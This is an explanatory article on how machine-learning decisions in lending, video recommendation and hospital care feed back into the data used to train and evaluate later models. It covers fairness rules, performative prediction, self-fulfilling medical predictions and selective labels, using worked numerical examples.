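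A fairness rule can push the lender further along the curve. Demographic parity, a common rule, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Suppose the lender also serves a much larger group and wants to approve 90% of its members. The larger group matters more to the lender's profit, so the common rate will be close to 90%, and the average score in the smaller group will fall. The rule, though meant to help the smaller group, would then make it harder for its members to get their next loan.

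Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black people with white non-Hispanic people. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. When the ratio was ten to one, they did not, because the lender approved so few people that even the equal rate stayed below the level at which it would lower the group's average score.

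A different rule, equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. It did not lower the average score in either case. But neither rule is always safer, because Liu and colleagues prove that equality of opportunity can lower the average score in other circumstances. They also prove that it can lead a lender to approve fewer members of the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

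These results don't show that equal approval rates harmed anyone in 2003. The scores are real, but the researchers chose the changes of 75 and 150 points, and they followed the effects for only one round of lending. They also assumed that a refusal does no damage on average. If people who were refused had to borrow elsewhere on worse terms, lending more would look better. It would also look better if the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, since it then approves too few members. Liu and colleagues find that such underestimates narrow the range of cases in which fairness rules do harm.

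They suggest that a lender could instead choose the approval rate that raises the group's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example above, it would approve 50 people if it could afford to. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a learning algorithm for such long-term effects that keeps the probability of producing an unfair model below a level the user sets. Both approaches need good information about how decisions later affect people.

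Pagan and colleagues cite this model as an example of a feature loop, because the loop changes the score. But a default usually reflects or causes money problems too, and Liu and colleagues say that their mathematics also works for changes in well-being. The model's arithmetic is the same either way, so an analyst who finds that a group's average score has fallen still has to find out whether its members have become poorer.

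### What watch time records

Pagan and colleagues also describe a feature loop that arises from a platform's choice of what to show. Platforms often measure a person's interest in something by how long they spend watching it. But people can watch only what they find, and they mostly find what the platform offers.

Suppose Carla likes cooking and football equally. In one week, the platform offers her 90 cooking videos and 10 football videos. She watches half the videos of each kind, spending ten minutes on each one, so the platform records 450 minutes of cooking and 50 of football. Daniel has the same tastes and viewing habits but gets 50 videos of each kind, so the platform records 250 minutes of each. A model that uses watch time to measure interest will estimate Carla's interest in cooking as nine times her interest in football.

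Carla's next offers depend on how the platform uses the record. If it divides next week's offers in proportion to watch time, she gets 90 cooking videos and 10 football videos again, and an imbalance that may have started by chance lasts indefinitely. If it offers only the topic with the most watch time, football disappears from her page. In both cases, Carla likes football as much as before.

Researchers have described the same problem for recommenders in general. Mansoury (2020) notes that recommended items become part of the history in a user's profile, which later recommendations depend on. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, add that the recommender shapes the behavioural data that developers use to update it.

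A simple correction is to divide watch time by the number of videos offered. Carla averaged five minutes per offered video on both topics, which correctly suggests equal interest. But the correction fails for a topic the platform never offers, because there is nothing to divide. It can also mislead if the platform offers its best cooking videos and a random selection of football videos, since Carla may be reacting to quality rather than topic.

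### A feature loop that removes a bias

Feedback can also make measurements more accurate. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, both groups of users have the same average interest, 0.5, but the platform's measure x understates interest in group 2 by an average of 0.2 and contains random error for both groups. As users respond to content, the platform updates x with new, accurate information. After 50,000 time steps, the average error in group 2 is close to zero, and the random errors have shrunk.

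The improvement comes from averaging. On this platform, x is the fraction of recommended items that a user has clicked on. Suppose a user's true interest is 0.6 but her record shows four clicks on ten items, so x is 0.4. If she clicks on 60% of the items she sees from then on, her record will show 10 clicks out of 20, then 28 out of 50, then 58 out of 100. The error shrinks from −0.2 to −0.1, −0.04 and −0.02 because the first ten items make up less and less of her record.

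This works only if new information keeps arriving about people whose measured values are too low. Otherwise, as with selective labels, an underestimate can last indefinitely. If the platform showed nothing to users with x below 0.5, the user in this example would stay at 0.4.

The rule for updating a score also matters. Under the rule that adds 75 points for a repayment and subtracts 150 for a default, a score doesn't settle at a correct value, however many loans a person takes. Someone who always has a 70% chance of repaying gains 7.5 points per loan on average, whatever her current score, and someone with a 60% chance loses 15. After enough loans, the first person would approach the top of the scale and the second the bottom, although their chances of repaying differ by only ten percentage points. Liu and colleagues use the rule for a single round, where this problem doesn't arise. But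 in a simulation of twenty years of lending, the rule itself would cause most of the widening gap between people's scores.

Chance can separate people too. Suppose two applicants both have a score of 650 and a 90% chance of repaying. One repays and her score rises to 725, while the other defaults through bad luck and her score drops to 500. Their scores are now 225 points apart, even if the default did no lasting damage to the second applicant's finances. If the lender refuses everyone below 600, she cannot earn the points back by repaying another of its loans.

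### Improvement and gaming

In the cases so far, people mostly react without trying to influence the system. Researchers use the term "strategic classification" for the study of people who respond strategically to a decision rule. A person who really improves in response creates an adversarial individual loop, while a person who games the rule, raising only the measurement, creates an adversarial feature loop.

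A changed person and a changed measurement can look identical in the data. Credit scores usually take into account the share of available credit a person is using. Suppose an applicant owes 2,000 dollars on a card with a limit of 4,000, so she is using 50%. That figure falls to 25% if she pays off 1,000 dollars, or if she opens a second card with the same limit and leaves it unused. Only the payment reduces her card debt. The lender can tell the two cases apart by checking her total debt, though even that can mislead, since she may have borrowed the 1,000 dollars from her brother.

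Scores on the SAT, the standard American college entrance test, are harder to interpret, because both studying and coaching can raise them. Suppose that 70% of students who score 1350 normally graduate from a certain college, and 80% of those who score 1400 do. One year, 100 students raise their scores from 1350 to 1400, and the college admits them all. About 80 will graduate if they have become as well prepared as other students with 1400, but only about 70 will if all they have learned is how to take the test.

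If 75 graduate, the college still can't tell whether half of them studied and half gamed the measure, or whether they all improved a little. It also has to wait four years to find out how many graduate. The college would learn more, and sooner, from a measure that coaching can't affect, such as a long piece of supervised work, for the same reason that tax records helped separate ability to repay from credit scores.

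How people respond depends partly on the rule. Students will study if they expect to benefit, and a rule can weaken that expectation for one group. Lydia Liu, first author of the credit score study, describes a hypothetical case of this in a Microsoft Research article about a paper she wrote with colleagues. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other, so the same score means different things in the two groups. A college begins by admitting everyone who scores above 1400.

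Many qualified students in the first group miss this cut-off, so fewer members of that group think it worth investing in their education. The next year, fewer qualified students score between 1200 and 1500. A score of 1450 is now more likely to come from an unqualified student in the second group, so the college raises the cut-off to 1500. That discourages the first group even more. Each year's data support the college's decision, although the earlier cut-off helped to produce those data.

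Liu reports that separate cut-offs for the two groups can backfire when no rule can identify qualified students without error. A group that starts with few qualified members may then continue to have few, whereas a common rule would have led more of its members to become qualified over time.

In the same model, subsidising real qualifications, for example by paying tuition at a good high school, always raises the share of qualified people in the disadvantaged group in the long run. Earlier research found that subsidies for gaming, such as money for test preparation that doesn't make students better qualified, could hurt the group they were supposed to help. The contrast is plausible, but the model assumes that people weigh costs and benefits rationally, and the researchers' own experiments used partly simulated data.

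## Outcome loops: predictions that change what they predict

In an outcome loop, a decision changes how the case turns out afterward. Studying and test coaching, by contrast, happen before a college decides whom to admit.

### A prediction that makes itself true

Suppose the lender's model marks 1,000 applicants as high-risk and predicts that 15% of them will default. The lender would normally reject them under its cut-off, but this time it lends to them at a higher interest rate. At the ordinary rate, 100 would have defaulted. The higher payments cause another 50 to default, bringing the total to 150, the predicted 15%.

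The model is then perfectly calibrated for this group, meaning the predicted probability matches the share who default. Yet the lender's decision caused a third of the defaults. The lender can't see this in the loan files, because they record only what happened at the higher rate, and each of the 150 defaults looks correctly predicted.

The lender may lose money too. Suppose each loan is 5,000 dollars and the higher rate brings in an extra 200 dollars from each of the 850 borrowers who repay, or 170,000 dollars in total. If the lender recovers nothing from defaulters, the 50 extra defaults cost it 250,000 dollars. But the 15% default rate makes the surcharge seem necessary.

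The other 100 would have defaulted anyway, though perhaps in June instead of March. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. The surcharge has the first effect on some borrowers and the second on others, and the lender can't tell which are which.

### A prediction that prevents what it predicts

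Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the opposite case. A hospital model warns staff when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and often prevent the drop in blood pressure.

Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk of low blood pressure, which is correct if they go untreated. Treatment prevents 40 of the 60 expected cases, so only 20 patients develop it. The model now appears to overstate the risk threefold, although 40 of its 80 apparent false alarms were patients who would have developed low blood pressure without treatment. The model looks less accurate as treatment becomes more effective, so a hospital that judges it by accuracy alone might switch it off.

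Retraining can do the same damage less visibly. A new model fitted to these records would estimate a 20% risk for similar patients. If that is too low to trigger an alert, staff will stop giving the treatment that lowered their risk.

### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* puts both cases into one mathematical form. Its main device is the distribution map D, which assigns to each model f the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying f. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(f) is the same for every model. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

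PR(f) = E[ℓ(z; f)], with z drawn from D(f).

Here z is a record (x, y), and ℓ measures how badly f predicts it. Because f determines both the prediction and the data, a developer can reduce the risk either by predicting better or by making outcomes easier to predict.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model has a lower loss. Refitting a stable model to those data gives the same model, so the developer has no reason to retrain it. However, a different model might have produced data on which it had a lower loss.

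The paper then asks when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. In each round, the developer deploys a model, collects the data that result, and fits the next model to those data alone. If the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), this process converges to a unique stable model whenever

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. When γ is larger, the best model shifts less in response to a change in the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

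*Performative Prediction* gives examples in which retraining never settles because one of the three assumptions fails: the loss isn't smooth, the loss isn't strongly convex, or ε is too large. Neural network losses are usually not convex in the network's parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses by changing the assumption about how the data respond.

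The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same distribution whenever a developer deploys it. This suits outcome loops whose effects end with the case, but it suits individual loops less well, because a borrower who lost her savings under last year's model applies this year in a different financial position.

### A worked example with one parameter

Suppose the lender gives everyone in the high-risk group the same predicted default probability p, and charges more interest the higher p is. The share who default is

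q = 0.10 + p/3.

At the ordinary interest rate, 10% of borrowers default, and every three percentage points of predicted risk lead to one more default per 100 borrowers. The lender's first model is fitted to loans at the ordinary rate and correctly predicts that 10% of them will default. The lender keeps lending to the whole group and refits the model after each round.

| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
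|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 14.4% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Limit | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Each time, the lender finds that it has underestimated the risk and raises its estimate. The estimates converge to the calibrated prediction of 15%, at which there are 50 extra defaults per 1,000 borrowers. If the loss is the squared error (y − p)², with y = 1 for a default, then β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Here ε is 1/3, and the distance from 15% shrinks to a third in each round.

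The stable prediction isn't the optimal one. Its average squared error is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. For any p, the performative risk is

PR(p) = 0.10 + 0.133p + 0.333p²,

which is lowest at p = 0. A model that predicted no defaults at all would be wrong about 100 people in 1,000, but the lender would charge everyone the ordinary rate and the average error would fall to 0.10.

In this group, minimising performative risk also minimises defaults, but that is a coincidence. Suppose half of another group would default if charged the ordinary rate, and q = 0.5 + 0.2p. The stable prediction is 62.5%, which matches the resulting default rate. The optimal prediction is 66.7%, which exaggerates the risk and raises the default rate to 63.3%. The optimal prediction still has a slightly lower average error, because outcomes are easier to predict the further they are from 50–50. A lender that minimised performative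 risk would therefore cause more defaults than one that simply retrained its model.

*Performative Prediction* proves that stable and optimal models can't be far apart when ε is small and the loss is well behaved. In the first example, its bound allows a distance of 33 percentage points, and the actual distance is 15. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) states more bluntly that stability has little bearing on whether a model's performative risk is low. It also proves that, under further conditions, performative risk is convex exactly when ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. Between the two limits, retraining still leads to a stable model, but a search for the optimal one may get stuck at a poor solution.

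### When retraining never settles

Cut-offs are a common reason for ε to be too large. Suppose all the patients on a ward will develop low blood pressure if untreated, and none will if treated. Staff treat everyone if the predicted risk is at least 50%, and the hospital refits its model every month to the previous month's patients. After a month without treatment, the model predicts 100%, so staff treat everyone and nobody develops low blood pressure. The next model predicts 0%, so staff treat nobody, everyone develops it, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. *Performative Prediction* uses the same mathematical example to show that a stable model need not exist.

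Real outcomes can jump at a cut-off too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, which step in to help students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a cut-off. In those data, students' actual chances of graduating jump at the cut-off. Even when a single stable model exists, finding it can be "PPAD-hard", meaning that a fast general method is unlikely.

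Farina and Perdomo avoid this with a mixture of models. Each round, the developer refits the model to all records so far and keeps that version, then finally chooses among the versions at random. Their proof uses regret, which is the total loss of the successive models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same records. After T rounds, the mixture is within Regret/T of being stable, however people respond to predictions. For strongly convex losses, regret grows only logarithmically in T, so the gap shrinks towards zero. The result extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

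If the hospital started with a prediction of 0% for the ward and then used all past months, its next predictions would be 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on. The predictions stop swinging wildly, and in the long run no fixed prediction would have had a noticeably lower average error on those records. But staff still treat everyone one month and nobody the next, so half the patients fall ill. The theorem guarantees a stable prediction error, but that does little for the patients who go untreated.

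### What survives a strong loop

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks where retraining settles when a model strongly influences outcomes. He assumes that the average outcome equals a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the prediction multiplied by a feedback strength b. The lender example has this form, with a stable signal of 10% and b = 1/3. If b were 1.2, successive predictions would be 10%, 22%, 36% and 54%, and would keep rising until everyone defaulted.

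Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. If the developer adds δ times the squared prediction to the squared error, each new prediction is

(stable signal + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

This converges if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the limit is the stable signal divided by 1 + δ − b. A large enough penalty therefore makes any loop of this kind converge.

The model recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. Suppose b is 1.2, δ is 2.4, and two groups have ordinary default rates of 5% and 10%. The predictions settle at 2.3% and 4.5%, while the actual default rates are 7.7% and 15.5%. The riskier group still gets twice the estimate of the safer one, though both estimates are far too low. That may be good enough for a platform that only has to rank videos, but a lender that sets prices from the estimates needs them to be accurate.

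Even the ranking can go wrong if some people are more sensitive to the decision than others. Without a penalty, a group with an ordinary default rate of 10% and b = 1/3 settles at 15%, while one with an ordinary rate of 9% and b = 1/2 settles at 18%, so the safer group ends up looking riskier. This could easily happen in lending, since a higher monthly payment matters more to people with little money left over. Hardt allows for such differences and acknowledges that the stable predictions then need not line up with the signal.

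The most useful result for the lender may be that it can measure the loop from three successive models. In the worked example, the first three predictions were 10%, 13.3% and 14.4%. The second change was a third as large as the first, so b is 1/3. Subtracting a third of the first prediction from the second gives 10%, the default rate at the ordinary interest rate. The lender could therefore discover the 50 extra defaults without making any loans at that rate.

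The calculation works only if nothing else changes between rounds. If a recession added one percentage point to defaults in the second round, the third prediction would be 15.4%, and the same steps would give an ordinary default rate of 7%. Hardt notes that changes over time can prevent a developer from identifying the feedback strength this way. The lender also needs outcomes for the whole group. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the case where some outcomes are missing.

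### A platform that measures its own influence

Pagan and colleagues simulate an outcome loop on the same video platform, where average interest is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. Users' interest stays fixed, but a recommendation now raises the probability that a user responds to the video by 20 percentage points, and not getting one lowers it by the same amount.

A user with an interest of 0.7 who gets the recommendation responds with probability 0.9. A user with an interest of 0.3 who doesn't get it responds with probability 0.1. The platform begins with an unbiased model, but each retraining moves the predictions closer to these more extreme probabilities. After about 10,000 steps, the prediction error settles near 0.2 for group 1 and −0.2 for group 2.

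These errors measure how far the prediction is from a user's true interest, which a real platform can't observe. The final model is accurate when compared with the recorded responses, but the loop has introduced a measurement bias into y, so the platform would take the difference between the two typical users to be 0.8 when it is really 0.4. Pagan and colleagues point out that people can keep getting recommendations because they clicked on similar ones, even if they aren't interested.

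### Accurate models that harm patients

A medical model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best predicted six-month survival, which a model calculates from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most.

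Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients in the slow-growing group and 50 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. Under the new policy, 70 in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 30 in the fast-growing group do. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Although 20 more patients die under the new policy, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

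The proof covers a simple setting where one yes-or-no feature determines treatment, the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so the direction of the change in AUC shows whether that group gained or lost.

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
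|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | nobody | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | nobody | harm | benefit |

The last row includes the sepsis alert if staff previously treated nobody, because successful treatment brings high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's and so lowers the AUC. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming unusually large treatment effects. They used no patient data, so the results show that such harm is possible under ordinary conditions but not how often it occurs.

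They also prove that if a model in the same setting is calibrated both on the old data and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or the treatment made no difference to the outcome for those whose treatment changed. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because a model that identifies patients whom radiotherapy doesn't help can spare them the side effects while survival stays the same. But the theorem does mean that a hospital hoping to improve the predicted outcome shouldn't expect its model to stay calibrated.

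### Retraining on outcomes that a model influenced

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a hospital that keeps retraining a model to predict patient deaths. They used 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, each with 47 features. About 10% of the patients had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, they changed the recorded outcome to death, as if doctors had trusted the prediction and given only palliative care. They then updated the model with the altered records and repeated the process with new patients.

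They set the initial false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly predicted would die, at 20%. With a standard statistical model and doctors who fully trusted it, this rate kept rising over about 50 updates, while the AUC hardly changed. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If every patient's predicted risk rises but the order stays the same, more survivors cross the cut-off and the AUC doesn't change.

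The false positive rate rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model using only the newest records, and most slowly when they also kept the original training data, which the model hadn't influenced. Refitting to the past year alone was among the worst update methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new record-keeping system. The effect was much weaker when doctors were more sceptical of the predictions.

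The experiment uses real records but simulates the influence on them. Full trust is an extreme assumption, since it turns every false prediction of death into a recorded death. The experiment therefore shows how errors can build up, but it does not measure how many patients any hospital has lost this way. Hospitals also cannot simply stop updating their models. In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call updates essential for dealing with changes in data and policy.

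Balcarcel and colleagues use ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to illustrate how such a loop might affect one group of patients. A model gives people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. These patients don't get it, and they die. The next model, fitted to those deaths, puts this group's chance of survival at 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some patients like them, but the hospital has no recent cases in which such patients received it. The percentages don't come from a clinical study.

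*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, while accepting that this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests studying patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, since their survival can show that a prediction of death was wrong. But doctors probably made exceptions for those who seemed most likely to survive, so the survival rate among them may be misleadingly high, like the repayment rate among applicants whom loan officers picked in interviews.

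## Deciding whether training data, evaluation data or both are biased

The type of feedback loop determines how the records are biased, and the way developers use those records determines which dataset is biased. Training a model on the records biases the training data, while testing a model on them biases the evaluation data. Most developers do both, so both datasets are biased. For example, if a hospital trains its next model on records of deaths that its last model helped to cause, it will usually test the new model on deaths from the same wards.

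Pagan and colleagues mention evaluation bias only in a footnote on retraining loops, but they define a retraining loop as one that changes the training or validation data, and they say an outcome loop can close through either. Sorting all five loops by the dataset they affect is an inference from these definitions that Pagan and colleagues do not state themselves.

### Biased compared with whom?

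Data are biased only in relation to the population they are supposed to represent. For the lender, that population could be people as they would be without its model, the people who apply now, or the people who will apply after the model's next update.

Whether data are biased can depend on which conditions they are meant to describe. In the earlier example of risk-based pricing, 10% of high-risk borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, but 13.3% default in the first round of pricing and 14.4% in the second. Loan files from the first round are therefore accurate about borrowers in that round, but they overstate the risk at the ordinary rate and understate the risk in the second round.

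*Performative Prediction* has a notation for judging one model on the data that another produces, the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(f, g) = E[ℓ(z; g)], with z drawn from D(f).

DPR(f, g) is the average loss of model g on the data that result from deploying model f. A lender that tests a new model g on loans it made under its current model f measures DPR(f, g), but after it switches to g, its average loss will be DPR(g, g). In the example, the second model has an average squared error of 0.116 on the first round's loans and 0.124 once the lender uses it. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, splits a model's performative risk into the risk under current conditions and the change that deployment causes, and a test on existing records measures only the first part.

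Neither part refers to a world without any model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that case, so it can distinguish the effect of deploying a system from the effect of retraining it. A stable model can have a large deployment effect even though its retraining effect is about zero. At the lender's stable prediction of 15%, for instance, deployment causes five extra defaults per 100 borrowers.

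The lender should choose the population that matches its decision. To decide whether to charge a surcharge, it needs the default rate without one. To set aside money for this year's losses, it needs the rate among current borrowers. A guarantee on next year's loans concerns borrowers nobody has records on yet.

### Five loops and three ways of using records

The table below compares the data with people as they would be without the lender's model. It covers three arrangements:

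- **Random split:** the lender fits and tests each model on a random split of its own loan files.
- **Frozen model:** the lender uses a model fitted to older records that its decisions didn't affect, never updates it, and monitors it on its own loan files.
- **Randomised test:** the lender fits a model to its loan files but tests it on applicants it approved at random.

| Loop | Random split | Frozen model | Randomised test |
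|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | both biased | evaluation only | both, since people who stay away are missing from the random sample too |
| Individual | both biased | evaluation only | both, since random approval doesn't restore anyone's savings |
| Feature | both biased | evaluation only | both, since the applicants' scores have already changed |
| Outcome | both biased | evaluation only | training only if the random sample gets ordinary terms, otherwise both |
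| Retraining | both biased | evaluation only | training only |

A randomised test is often a good way to keep bias out of the evaluation data because it restores missing records. It therefore deals with a retraining loop, but it doesn't reverse changes in people. For example, *KuaiRand* (2022), a recommendation dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, includes videos that the platform showed to users at random. Researchers can use such data to learn what users think of videos the recommender would never have offered them. But if the recommender has already given someone a taste for cooking videos, their responses to random videos will accurately measure only the new taste.

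For outcome loops, it matters what the lender randomises. If it approves people at random but still charges the risky ones more, the surcharge will cause defaults in the test sample as well.

Several entries change if the lender cares only about the people who apply now. Sampling and individual loops then don't bias recent records, because those records describe the people the lender wants to know about. Feature and outcome loops don't bias them either, as long as scores and loan terms keep working the same way. A retraining loop still biases them, because the people the lender refuses are also applicants.

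A frozen model's training data describe people before the lender influenced them, so the training data, rather than the monitoring data, may be wrong about current applicants.

A test set can become outdated in the same way. Suppose the lender kept one from before applicants started opening extra credit lines, when 90% of people with a score of 650 repaid. Now 86% do. On the old test set, a new model that correctly predicts 86% will appear to underestimate repayment by four points, while an outdated model that predicts 90% will appear accurate. Keeping a test set away from the loop protects it from contamination, but the lender still has to check that the test data represent the people it now serves.

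### Frozen models with biased monitoring

Many organisations freeze a model so that its behaviour stays predictable. This keeps new feedback out of the training data, but the model's decisions still affect the records people use to evaluate it.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for medical alerts. Its example is a sepsis model that predicts what will happen to a patient under standard care. When staff respond to an alert with extra treatment, nobody learns what would have happened without it. If a hospital monitors the model only on patients who got no extra treatment, it leaves out mostly patients with a high predicted risk, and how many it leaves out depends on how far staff trust the model.

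Suppose that each month the model assigns a 10% risk to 500 patients and a 40% risk to another 500, and that both figures are right for patients who get only standard care. It raises an alert for everyone in the 40% group. The hospital counts an error when a patient with an alert stays well or a patient without one falls ill.

| Month | Patients with an alert whom staff treat | Untreated patients | Errors among them | Error rate |
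|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 290 | 32% |
| 6 | 400 | 600 | 110 | 18% |

The error rate falls by almost half, although neither the model nor the patients have changed. Staff have come to trust the alerts, so fewer high-risk patients remain in the monitoring data. If staff trust fell, the error rate would rise and might set off a false alarm. Growing trust could also hide a real decline in the model's accuracy.

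The hospital can avoid this by comparing patients who have the same predicted risk. In both months, 40% of the untreated patients with an alert fall ill, as the model predicted. Feng and colleagues show that this comparison is valid under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the staff's choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would fall ill without treatment. The hospital can make this more plausible by also accounting for other recorded information that staff use.

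The other condition is that any bias from the staff's choice stays constant. Suppose staff always treat the sickest of the patients with an alert, so that only 30% of the untreated ones fall ill. The hospital can't use this figure to judge the 40% prediction, but it can still watch for changes. A rise from 30% to 36% would mean that the model or the patients had changed. This stops working if staff gradually get better at spotting the sickest patients, because the bias then changes too. Since staff's trust and skill tend to change after a new system arrives, a hospital shouldn't assume that the bias is constant in the first months.

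Feng and colleagues also applied their method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm for the frozen version during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated, so freezing a model also has a drawback. A hospital that updates its model instead should use separate records for updating and monitoring, because their proof that the method is valid requires this.

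*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that when a model affects outcomes, a hospital has to define in causal terms what it is monitoring, such as the accuracy of predictions about untreated patients. That definition determines whether the hospital can use ordinary records or needs an experiment.

Monitoring can also fail because the rule under test determines which outcomes are measured. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that uses automated test scores to decide whether to release changes to an AI support agent. The company's past data contain both the score of each change and its real effect on customers. Once it starts releasing high-scoring changes without an experiment, it measures real effects only for the rest. High scores could then stop leading to solved problems, and the remaining experiments would not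 show it. The paper recommends auditing a random share of the releases, which would let the company measure some of the missing outcomes.

Biased evaluation data can also make a company choose the wrong model. Recommender developers often compare new models on feedback that users gave to an older one, and *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) warns that what the older model recommended distorts the comparison. Suppose model A predicts users' reactions correctly for 80% of popular videos and 20% of obscure ones, while model B manages 75% and 50%. If the older model mostly recommended popular videos, so that they make up 95% of the log, A scores 77% overall and B scores 74%. On an even mix of popular and obscure videos, A would score 50% and B 62.5%. The log can favor A in this way even if the developers trained both models on unbiased data.

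### An error that the loan files can't show

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, which approves 600 and refuses 400. The table shows how many defaults the model predicts and how many there would be if every applicant got a loan.

| Applicants | Number | Predicted defaults | True defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 30 (5%) | 30 (5%) |
| Refused | 400 | 160 (40%) | 80 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 110 (11%) |

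The lender has outcomes only for the 600 people it approved. The model predicts their default rate exactly, so the loan files show no calibration error, even though the model overstates the default rate among all applicants by eight percentage points.

The mistake can matter a great deal to the people the lender refuses. If their true default rate is 20%, it could be that a quarter of 300 of them would default, while the other 100 are as reliable as the lender's customers, so the lender is turning away 100 good borrowers. The mistake could also go the other way. If 60% of the refused applicants would default, the overall rate would be 27%, and the loan files would look exactly the same.

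From these files alone, the lender can say only that the overall default rate is between 3%, if none of the refused applicants would default, and 43%, if all of them would. Other evidence about these applicants can narrow the range. If the lender can justify a rate of between 10% and 50% for the refused group, the overall rate must be between 7% and 23%. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* uses limits like these to retrain a model cautiously, by preparing for the worst case among the people whose outcomes are missing.

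Bias is hardest to notice when the training and evaluation data share it, because a test can only reveal where a model disagrees with the records. If only the evaluation data are biased, an accurate model may appear to fail, which gives a reason to investigate. If only the training data are biased, a good test set will expose the model's errors. But if both lack the same people, the test won't reveal the gap. A larger sample of approved loans doesn't help, because it still includes none of the people the lender refused. Having 60,000 loans instead of 600 would only make the 5% figure more precise.

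#### Why reweighting doesn't solve it

Under some conditions, a developer can correct for missing outcomes by giving certain records more weight. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows how to do this when the mix of people is also about to change. If a lender approved half of the applicants with certain features, each approved applicant's record has to count twice. If such applicants will be three times as common next year, each of those records has to count six times.

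Ulichney and Coston's method assumes that the lender's choice of whom to approve depended only on recorded features, and that people with the same features repay equally often in both populations. They point out that neither assumption can be checked directly from the data. Individual and outcome loops can violate the second assumption.

The method also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Under a strict cut-off, the 400 refused applicants had none, so there are no records for them to weight. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found in simulations that calibration measured on the labelled cases stayed correct when selection depended only on features. That fits the lender's case, where the 5% figure is right for people with high enough estimates but gives no information about anyone below the cut-off.

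#### How large the error can be

Lenders rarely learn how biased their data are, because they would have to lend to people they expect to default. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) includes data from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 whom Monedo had approved in the normal way.

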